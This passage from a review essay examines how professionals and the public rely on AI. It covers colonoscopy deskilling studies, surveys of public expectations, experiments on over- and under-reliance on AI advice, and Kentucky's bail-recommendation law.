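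| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

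The AI's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. After the AI was introduced, detection was 2.9 points higher in colonoscopies with it on than in those with it off. But detection with the AI on was 3.1 points lower than before the AI was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors in them had already grown used to it and did worse without it. In a commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

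The most serious objection to the study is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen whether the AI was on or off, and both later rates were below 28.4%. Doctors who had become less attentive in general could also have produced this pattern. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

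Doctors with nearly twice as many patients may also have hurried. Zhou notes that the study has no data on how long they took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The largest falls came at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, so some of the decline may have been a return to normal after a few unusually good months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per colonoscopy.

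Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. According to Centrum.cz, Romańczyk said the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less without the AI or examined patients differently, and the team did not test whether the effect was reversible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. If the Polish doctors had kept this habit when they worked without AI, they might have needed only a reminder to look harder, but they would have needed practice if they had become worse at recognising adenomas.

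A longer study in Japan found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. The study involved 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies before the AI arrived continued to improve when they worked without it. Those who started below 25% neither improved nor got worse.

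Three years is a much better test of lasting skill loss than three months, but this study has weaknesses too. It covered one centre and left out novices, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the team included developers of the AI. A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the group without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study did not randomise patients, so the rooms without AI may also have received more people with serious disease. Either way, the finding concerns what doctors miss while the AI is on, which a steady overall detection rate could hide.

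*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the studies of deskilling inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. The Polish result is a good reason for hospitals that use AI to measure detection without it, but it doesn't establish that experienced doctors lose their skills within three months.

### Does it matter if they do?

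Some skills become unnecessary. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, makes a similar point in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, giving the example of the stethoscope, which replaced older ways of examining the heart and lungs.

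The surgeons could let their old skill go because the new methods had become good enough to deal with the complications they caused. An AI that needs a doctor to catch its mistakes is not yet that good. The doctor needs the same skill to notice that the AI has missed an adenoma as she would need to find the adenoma without it. Losing that skill would therefore lead to more omission errors even if the AI were never switched off. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, told Rosenbluth that AI differs from earlier tools because it needs long-term human supervision. Developers train an algorithm on data from a particular time, and it may perform worse as the world changes.

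### When the model changes

Hospitals and software companies also replace the models, often before anyone could learn their weaknesses from experience. The doctor who sees one error every 50 working days would see only two or three in the six months between updates. Her conclusions from those errors might be wrong for the new version.

A new model can be much better on average but worse at some tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe the performance of leading systems as "jagged" because these systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail on simpler ones. This can turn a good habit into a bad one. In an invented example, a doctor sees 900 patients with common conditions and 100 with rare ones. She catches half of the old model's errors. The new model is so reliable on common conditions that she relaxes and catches only a tenth of its errors.

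| | Old model: errors | Old model: errors she misses | New model: errors | New model: errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 90 | 45 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Rare conditions | 10 | 5 | 15 | 13.5 |
| All patients | 100 | 50 | 24 | 21.6 |

She now misses fewer than half as many errors overall, so the hospital has good reason to be pleased with the new model. But she misses nearly three times as many among patients with rare conditions. If she had kept checking everything as before, she would have protected those patients better, but spent most of her effort on common cases where the model was almost always right. A colleague who had learned to distrust the old model might reject much of the new one's good advice.

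Research has the same problem. Tanner describes a study published in 2026 in which o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in 2024, matched or outperformed doctors at diagnosis. We can learn little from that result about how often a current model is wrong, or from CORA's 87.5% about the next system that searches medical guidelines.

Findings about how people respond to AI advice may stay valid longer than findings about particular AI models. Vinas and colleagues used no real AI, so new models can't make their results out of date. Physicians who let a wrong label influence which patients they treat would probably do the same with a better system, though they would see fewer wrong labels.

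People may miss a larger share of an AI's errors as those errors become rarer, so multiplying a new model's error rate by the share missed in an older experiment could underestimate how many errors people will miss. For example, with the figure for Dratsch's most experienced radiologists, this calculation gives about five or six wrong readings per 1,000 mammograms for a new tool that is wrong once in 100 cases.

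## What does the public expect of AI, and how do those expectations form?

Patients and borrowers have even less chance than professionals to learn from experience how often a particular AI is wrong. They still have expectations of AI, meaning beliefs about what it can do, where people should use it and what they are owed when it is used. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. It found that 49% use chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from 33% in 2024, though the size of the rise is approximate because Pew changed the question. One in five adults, or about two in five chatbot users, uses chatbots for medical advice.

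Yet only 16% think AI will have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expect a negative one. People are slightly less pessimistic about its effect on their own lives, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one.

Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do and are also the most pessimistic about it. But older adults are not more hopeful (Pew Research Center, 2026).

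| Age | Expect a negative effect on society | Expect a positive effect | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 17% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 35% | 15% | 21% |

The share of people who expect a negative effect is 13 percentage points higher in the youngest group than in the oldest, while the share who are unsure is 13 points lower. Almost equal shares of the two groups expect a positive effect, so the difference may be that more young people have made up their minds.

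In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% were more excited.

### How people use what they distrust

A person's view of AI's effect on society, trust in the companies that make it and confidence in a particular answer are three different attitudes, and any of them can change without the others. A woman who asks a chatbot whether she can take a hay fever tablet with her blood pressure medicine may believe the answer even if she thinks that AI will put her son out of work and that the company behind the chatbot will misuse her medical details. A scandal about leaked data would lower her trust in the company but give her no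 reason to think the answer about the tablets was wrong.

The best-known survey questions are about AI's effects on society and the companies that make it. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten adults are not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly, and 71% think AI will make their personal information less secure. Neither finding shows whether people think a chatbot's answers are right. A closer measure from the same survey is that 28% of all adults say chatbots help them stay informed, while 5% say chatbots make them less informed. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so nearly six in ten users say chatbots help them stay informed.

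People also read AI's answers without choosing to. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, more than the share who use chatbots. Another 10% weren't sure whether they read them.

Similar gaps between use and trust appear at work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, describes a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In most North American and European countries, about half of employees regularly used AI at work, but only 40% to 48% said they trusted it. If 50% of employees in a country use AI and 45% trust it, at least 5% use it without trusting it. The share could be much larger, because some who trust AI may not use it.

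### Outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. In Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across 25 countries. The most common answer across those countries was equal concern and excitement, with a median of 42%.

The polling company Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately. In its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), almost equal numbers of people across 32 countries say AI makes them excited and nervous, and many say both. People in Asia and Latin America are more positive on average than those in Europe and North America. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of people in Britain said products and services that use AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and 29% said they were excited.

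Stanford HAI reports on the previous year's Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. In it, 59% said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said these products and services made them nervous, so at least 11% must have held both views. Only 48% trusted companies that use AI to keep their personal data protected. A much larger share, 79%, said products and services should have to disclose that they use AI.

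Some of the difference between countries may reflect trust in government more than views of the technology. In the United States, 31% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% in Singapore and an average of 54%. A Singaporean and an American could have the same opinion of a diagnostic tool but disagree about whether AI will turn out well, because they expect different things from the people in charge of it. The samples also differ. The University of Melbourne survey took place online, for example, and its respondents in Nigeria were more urban and educated than the country's population as a whole.

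### Medicine, jobs and courts

Public expectations of AI differ widely between its uses, and a single question about "AI" does not capture those differences. In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts whether AI would have a positive effect in various areas over the next 20 years. The table shows some of the answers, as Stanford HAI reports them.

| Area | Adults expecting a positive effect | AI experts expecting a positive effect | Gap in points |
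|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% | 40 |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% | 50 |
| The economy | 21% | 69% | 48 |
| Criminal justice | 19% | 32% | 13 |
| News | 10% | 18% | 8 |
| Elections | 9% | 11% | 2 |

The public is almost twice as likely to expect good results from AI in medicine as in jobs. This may be because people think about medical AI as patients, who benefit from a better diagnosis, but think about AI in jobs as workers, who may be replaced by better software. By June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%.

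Even "medical care" includes software that designs drugs, books appointments and reads scans. Someone could welcome the first two uses but want a doctor to read their scans, so the 44% figure does not measure how many patients would accept an AI's diagnosis.

The gap between the experts and the public doesn't show that the public is wrong. Pew's experts were based in the US, had written papers or given talks for AI conferences, and said their work concerned AI. They should know more than most people about what the systems can do, but many also make their living from AI. Whether AI improves criminal justice depends on courts as well as software, and the experts were much less hopeful about its effect there than in medicine.

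Experts and the public also disagree about how capable AI will become. Stanford HAI describes a forecasting project in which the public's predictions about AI's capabilities matched the experts' in only 9% of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. So people can expect less of the technology than experts do and still expect more harm from it, because even a mediocre system can cause harm if an employer uses it to replace staff.

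### Where expectations come from

Surveys give conflicting signs about how personal use of AI affects people's expectations of it. Young Americans use AI more than older ones and are more pessimistic about it. But the University of Melbourne survey found that countries such as India, China and Nigeria had the most use of AI at work and some of the highest trust in it. Neither pattern shows how using AI affects a person's views. Young people may be pessimistic because they are about to look for work, and trust may lead employees to use AI, rather than result from using it.

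Changes over time are no clearer. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who use ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44%, but the share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both years, with small dips in between. If using AI strongly reassured or strongly alarmed people, that share should have changed, unless something else cancelled out the effect. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 42% to 55%.

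Random assignment gives better evidence. Dietvorst's experiments used it to study the effect of seeing a model make mistakes, but they concerned particular tasks, not AI in general. Researchers could test the effect of ordinary chatbot use the same way by giving a subscription to a random half of a group of non-users and comparing the two halves' views six months later.

News coverage may explain the earlier rise in concern. Nearly all of the increase among Americans as a whole came between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT had just become famous and newspapers were running many stories about AI. But people were also trying AI, hearing about it from colleagues and wondering about their jobs, and the national figures can't separate these influences.

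Reports of AI failures may affect public expectations more than reports of successes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people gave disproportionate weight to an algorithm's failures when judging it. This fits Dzindolet and colleagues' proposal that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. The research doesn't show how much news reports affect those judgements, because reading that a chatbot invented a court case is different from watching a model get your own forecast wrong. Someone who reads about the court case may blame the lawyer for being careless.

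Fiction probably affects what people picture when they hear the term "AI". In *Scary Robots*, a UK survey that Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published in 2019, 42% of people gave a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. Films may have led people to associate AI with robots, but real machines may have too, since 13% of American adults now say they have a robot vacuum cleaner with AI features. Surveys like *Scary Robots* can show that people's ideas resemble fiction, but not that fiction caused them.

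Colleagues and employers may also influence expectations. The University of Melbourne researchers asked employees whether their organisation supported AI with a strategy, training and rules for its use. Support was highest in emerging economies, where trust and use were also high. In India, 85% to 90% of employees reported such support. Training may well make people trust AI more, but an organisation may also offer training because its staff already use AI and want help. Doctors and lawyers influence expectations too, partly by using AI in front of their patients and clients.

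The 40-point gap over medical care suggests that experts' optimism doesn't simply spread to everyone else. But most people will never meet someone who presents papers at AI conferences, so we can learn little from the gap about how a friend or family doctor influences their expectations.

### How promises shape what people meet

Companies' claims can persuade people that a product works, but they can also affect people who don't believe them. Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology attract money and attention and so shape what gets built. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente reviewed this research in 2006.

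In a hypothetical example, a company promises that its software will halve the time radiologists spend on each scan. Investors fund the company because of the promise, and it hires engineers who might otherwise have worked on something else. Hospitals hear that their rivals are interested and set aside money to buy the product. The promise has now become a target, and the engineers work on speed because the hospitals expect it. A rival idea, such as software that finds rare diseases but saves no time, may never get funding, even if it would have helped patients more.

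This can happen without the company lying or the public trusting it. A patient who thinks the claims are nonsense may still have her scan read with the software because the people who bought it were more hopeful than she is. This is another way AI can spread through a society that distrusts it. The theory rests mainly on histories of particular technologies, which can trace how a promise led to a budget but can't show what would have happened without it.

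Companies also pay for some of the surveys that describe public opinion. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 21 countries for Google and reported that people preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. Stanford HAI's chart of the results labels the two options as advancing science, medicine and other fields, and protecting industries through regulation. Someone who wants both new medicines and strict rules has no good answer to that question. In a separate US survey that asked about regulation itself, 41% thought federal rules on AI would not go far enough and 27% thought they would go too far. Both results may be accurate, but either one alone would mislead a politician about what voters want.

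### When a system meets or misses expectations

The marketing researcher Richard Oliver set out a theory in 1980, now called expectation disconfirmation, of how people judge a product once they have used it. Their satisfaction depends on the gap between what they expected and what they think they got:

disconfirmation = perceived performance − expectation

Suppose an AI answers correctly 90% of the time. A patient who expected 99% is disappointed, while one who expected 70% is pleased. A company that exaggerates may therefore win customers and then lose them, while one that promises less may have happier customers without improving its product.

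Oliver's theory is about perceived performance, which can differ from actual performance when the product is advice. A patient can easily judge whether a chatbot was quick, polite and clear, but she may never find out whether it was right. If it confidently gives her the wrong diagnosis and she recovers anyway, it has met her expectations. Patients, and doctors who rarely learn how their cases ended, can therefore give high satisfaction ratings to a system that often misleads them.

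Much research on the theory uses questionnaires that ask people about their expectations and satisfaction at the same time. Someone unhappy with a product may then remember expecting more than she did. Dietvorst's airline experiment avoided this problem by measuring expectations separately in people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts and in people who had. The forecasts fell short of what people expected, and people who saw them lost confidence in the model, as the theory would predict if confidence behaves like satisfaction.

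### Do general attitudes predict reliance on a given answer?

General attitudes often predict particular actions poorly. In a 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women about birth control and found out two years later whether they had used the pill. The women's attitudes to birth control in general correlated only .08 with their use of the pill, while their attitudes to using it during those two years correlated .57. By analogy, asking a patient whether AI is good for society may reveal very little about how she will treat a chatbot's answer about her tablets.

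In an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, Beck and colleagues tested the link between general attitudes to AI and reliance on it among 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included mistakes like those that real language models make.

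All ten tables were the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied three things:

- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Workers who rejected a figure either had to type in the correct one or did not.
- Half of the workers could earn a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. The AI's figure was wrong in four and right in three. Accepting a wrong figure was over-reliance, since participants could check it against the table, and rejecting a right one was under-reliance.

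A week before the task, some of the workers answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more of both the right and the wrong figures, and were less accurate overall. According to the abstract of the published version of *Bias in the Loop*, attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics such as age and sex.

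People's attitude to AI was the one part of the experiment that the researchers could not randomise. Someone who dislikes AI may also read more carefully or know more about tables, so the attitude itself may make no difference. Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, and the pattern remained, but they couldn't adjust for what they hadn't measured. They had attitude scores for only 1,230 of the 2,784 workers. Just 39% of the people who took the attitude survey came back for the task, so the researchers filled the remaining places with people from the same online platform who had not taken the survey.

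The sceptics' greater accuracy also depends on how often the AI was wrong. In the tables that counted, it was wrong more than half of the time, so a general tendency to reject its figures made people more accurate. A hypothetical example shows how the result could reverse with a more accurate system.

| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures rejected | 70% | 60% |
| Right figures accepted | 75% | 85% |
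| Accuracy when 4 in 7 figures are wrong | 72% | 71% |
| Accuracy when 1 in 10 figures is wrong | 74.5% | 82.5% |

Each person behaves the same way in both situations. The sceptic does slightly better with the poor AI and much worse with the good one, because she rejects so many right answers. An employer that hired sceptics because of the experiment could make worse decisions if its AI were usually right. In a job where a missed error could kill someone, the sceptic might still be the better choice.

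Scepticism also can't replace knowledge. The workers caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. In one table, the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

The randomised parts of the experiment give clearer evidence of cause. Requiring the extra effort of typing in the correct figure made people reject fewer of the AI's figures, both wrong and right, which increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance. These effects roughly offset each other. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The bonus had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only 75 pence or because people were already trying hard.

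Whether the first three figures were right or wrong also made no clear difference. Dietvorst found that people lose confidence in a model after they see it err, but Dietvorst's volunteers learned how each forecast had turned out. Beck's workers had to find the mistakes themselves. Some probably didn't notice when the first three figures were wrong, so those errors couldn't have lowered their expectations.

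By contrast, general attitudes to AI did not predict how often the physicians in Vinas's study treated patients with the invented disease. That study had only 223 participants, so it could have missed a modest link like the one Beck found. The physicians also had to decide whether to treat a patient, which depends on much more than whether they believe a label. General attitudes may matter more when the whole task is to accept or reject the AI's output, as it was for Beck's workers.

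## How do public expectations reach the professional's decision?

Other people's attitudes to AI can affect a doctor's decisions, even though her own general attitude may be a poor guide to how she treats her next patient. Patients can refuse her advice or find another doctor. Colleagues choose whether to refer patients to her, her employer sets rules about AI software, and if a patient comes to harm, a jury may have to decide whether she was right to follow the AI's advice. She has to guess what they expect, and her guess can influence her just as much if it is wrong.

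### Patients who accept or refuse

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) compared people's willingness to use healthcare from human and automated providers. When the provider was automated, people were less likely to use the care, were willing to pay less for it, and responded less to differences in how well providers performed.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the resistance to "uniqueness neglect", a concern that AI will overlook what is unusual about a patient. For example, a man who once reacted badly to a common painkiller may worry that a machine will treat him like everyone else. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

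In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the human only when both providers had equally good records. When people knew that the AI performed better, they clearly preferred the AI. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had claimed only that people resist AI when all else is equal. The two positions are compatible. A patient who dislikes automation as much as losing 5 percentage points of accuracy would choose a doctor who is right 90% of the time over an AI that is right 93% of the time, but would choose the AI if it were right 97% of the time.

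Patients rarely know such figures, so they may have little to go on except a label. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) tested the effect of the label alone in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. In two experiments, with 1,050 and 1,230 people, everyone read the same four online exchanges on topics such as acid reflux and giving up smoking. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had checked them. The researchers told some participants that the answers came from a doctor, others that they came from an AI, and the rest that they came from a doctor and an AI working together.

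Participants found the advice less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved, though just as easy to understand. In the second experiment, they were also less willing to follow it. These effects were small. If you picked at random one participant who thought the advice came from a human doctor and one who thought AI was involved, the first would be more willing to follow it about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. About a fifth of each group tried to save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, with no clear difference between the groups.

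Uniqueness neglect doesn't easily explain this result, because the participants were judging answers to other people's questions. The doctor's involvement also didn't help, whereas in Longoni's experiments resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a human. The results may differ because of who seemed to be in charge. Longoni's human provider made the decision, while the joint label in Reis's second experiment described a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised.

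Later experiments have also found a modest preference for humans. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for family doctors. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 when the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.32 when it said the doctor used AI for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment. The study did not include an advertisement mentioning some other new tool, so people may partly have been reacting to seeing something unusual in a doctor's advertisement.

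In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) compared the effect of the source of health advice with the effect of its content. They told 1,502 US adults that the advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some advice was what most people would expect, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Other advice was accurate but surprising, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely.

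On a four-point scale, agreement that the patient should follow the advice averaged 3.36 for the human nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. Whether the advice was surprising mattered more than its source. Agreement averaged 3.40 for expected advice and 3.12 for surprising advice, and this gap was widest for chest discomfort, where the stakes were higher. A doctor who passes on an AI's correct but unexpected suggestion may therefore meet resistance mainly because it is unexpected, and she might meet nearly as much if the suggestion were her own.

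People who were more sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as slightly more competent, with a correlation of .18. A doctor who hides her use of AI to reassure everyone could therefore lose a little credibility with some of these sceptical patients.

These experiments measured what people said about imaginary patients and doctors. They show why a doctor might avoid AI or keep quiet about using it, but they did not test whether doctors actually do either. Keeping quiet would also go against what people commonly say in opinion surveys, that they want services to disclose their use of AI.

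### What a banker adds

In their savings-bank experiment, Yang and colleagues observed customers making decisions with real money at stake. One of Germany's largest savings banks was considering letting customers invest in personal loans, and the researchers trained an AI that predicted which borrowers would default with 73% accuracy. In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. The bankers made the final decision on whether to recommend each investment.

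The bankers moved their answers closer to the AI's but did not copy them. Their final risk ratings differed from the AI's by an average of nearly one step on a seven-step scale, and 30% of their recommendations differed from the AI's. Changing their answers did not clearly make the bankers' recommendations more or less accurate. They had only the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, so they had no soft information to add.

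That autumn, the researchers recruited customers at two branches and gave each of them €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. A lottery decided which customers would receive the proceeds of one decision. Customers chose first alone and then again after receiving advice. One group received advice from the AI, and a second received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker. The AI's advice and the banker's differed on two of the ten loans, and each was right on seven.

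On the four loans where the advice and risk ratings were the same with or without a banker, customers followed the advice 79.2% of the time when a banker was involved and 68.3% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjustment for differences in the advice and the customers, the banker's involvement raised the rate at which customers followed the advice by 15.5 percentage points. The effect was clearest for riskier loans, but its exact size is uncertain because only 130 customers remained in the analysis.

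Customers followed the advice about as often when they heard only about the banker as when they heard about both the banker and the AI, so they did not seem to value the combination in particular. A later online experiment with 87 participants supports this. Everyone saw the same advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time, yet people followed it more when a banker was involved. Before they learned that figure, they expected bankers alone to be right less than 70% of the time. The difference seems to have come from emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people felt relying on the adviser, particularly when they were unsure of their own choices.

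In the bank, customers earned more because they were more willing to follow the advice. As with persuasive explanations, that willingness would have cost them money if the advice had been bad. The banker's involvement can reassure customers whether the advice is good or bad, so a bank has a commercial reason to keep her even if she doesn't improve it.

### Colleagues who judge

Patients usually can't judge a doctor's skill, so they often depend on referrals from other professionals. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one at the savings bank, tested how using AI affects a doctor's standing with those professionals. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine, a US health system, read about a doctor choosing a new drug for a patient with diabetes. Depending on the version, the doctor used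 no AI, based the decision mainly on it, or used it only to check a decision.

| Average rating | No AI | AI as a check | AI as the main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1–7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience provided (1–5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

The low ratings for the doctor who relied mainly on AI may be reasonable criticism of letting software decide. The lower ratings for the doctor who used AI as a check are harder to justify, since she still made her own decision. Her competence rating was about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary) below that of the doctor without AI. In Reis's advertisements, diagnostic or therapeutic AI lowered the public's ratings of competence by only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The two studies described doctors differently, but there is no sign in them that fellow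 professionals are more forgiving than patients.

The same clinicians rated AI moderately useful for making accurate assessments (an average of 4.30 out of 7) and preferred a version customised for their institution (4.96). So they could value the tool and still think less of someone who needed it. A doctor who shares their view has a reason to use AI in private, where colleagues can't help her notice its mistakes.

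The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, and those who replied may have had stronger views than the rest. They answered in August and September 2024, and the stigma may have faded since, as more doctors have started using AI. The study did not measure referrals, so it can't show whether a doctor would lose patients because of lower ratings.

### How Kentucky changed the blame for a mistake

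Bail decisions give better evidence that professionals can change their own choices when the likely blame for a mistake changes. The public could see a Kentucky judge's mistake if she released someone who then missed court or committed a crime, but nobody could prove she was wrong to jail someone who would have behaved well. Albright studied what happened when the state recommended release in cases where judges already had access to the same information about risk.

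From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used one fixed scoring system, which gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. A court officer could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but did not give the points. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without cash bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

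The law set a much more lenient standard than judges had been using. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without cash bail. To match judges' existing practice, the state would have had to recommend release only below 4 points instead of below 14. The right cutoff depended on how many people the state wanted to keep in jail, so the score could not determine it.

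Albright compares two theories of why a recommendation might affect judges' decisions. If it helps judges only by improving their predictions, the new law should have changed nothing, since a recommendation to release a defendant meant only that the risk was low or moderate, which judges already knew. If it also reduces the blame judges face for a mistake, they should have released more low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail, while decisions about high-risk defendants stayed the same.

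The blame theory assumes that a judge compares two expected costs to herself:

cost of requiring cash bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost of jailing someone

cost of release without cash bail = chance of misconduct × blame for that misconduct

Suppose a defendant has a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge requires cash bail, and a 15% chance of misconduct if she releases him without it. If her loss is 10 units when he stays in jail and 40 when he commits misconduct, her expected loss is 5 from requiring cash and 6 from release, so she requires cash. A recommendation to release lets her share the blame for misconduct with the legislature. If that reduces her loss from misconduct to 30, her expected loss from release falls to 4.5, and she releases him even though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

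Release without cash bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a starting rate of 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants. But the law had also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase could have come from judges who were hearing the risk level for the first time.

To separate these effects, Albright compared defendants just above and just below the lines between risk levels, before and after the law. The table shows how much more often defendants just below each line were released without cash bail than those just above it.

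| Line between risk levels | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

Before the law, the gap at the line between moderate and high risk came from the different risk labels and from earlier felony convictions, which were more common among people just above the line. Subtracting that gap from the one after the law removes those influences and leaves 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14 were released without cash bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

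Comparing defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk shows how much of that could be due to risk levels becoming compulsory. These defendants received the same recommendation, so only the label differed. The label's effect before the law was 80% as large as afterwards (7.9 / 9.9), which suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases. If so, the label's full effect at the upper line could be at most 8.1 points (6.5 / 0.8). The fifth of cases in which judges began using risk levels only after the law could account for at most a fifth of this, or 1.6 points. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, an increase of 30% to 40%.

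These figures depend on less than three months of data from before the law, so the 80% is a rough estimate. Another test does not rely on that estimate and uses cases of people accused of minor offences who scored zero points. A judge could tell without any label that these defendants were low-risk, yet their rate of release without cash bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The study supports the blame theory, which correctly predicted a change that better predictions could not explain. But the study did not measure blame, and other explanations would predict the same change. Judges may have felt some duty to obey the legislature, or taken the recommendation as information about what the public wanted. They still required cash bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended release, so they were not simply following orders.

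Albright also gives examples of officials avoiding or receiving blame. Judges in New York City said they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, critics called for the district attorney's removal over a low bail for someone who later killed, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. So a recommendation can protect judges from blame if they follow it and expose them to blame if they don't. The Kentucky results cover the judges' leniency but not their accuracy, so they don't show whether the judges now relied on the tool too much or had previously been too cautious.

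### What mock jurors punish

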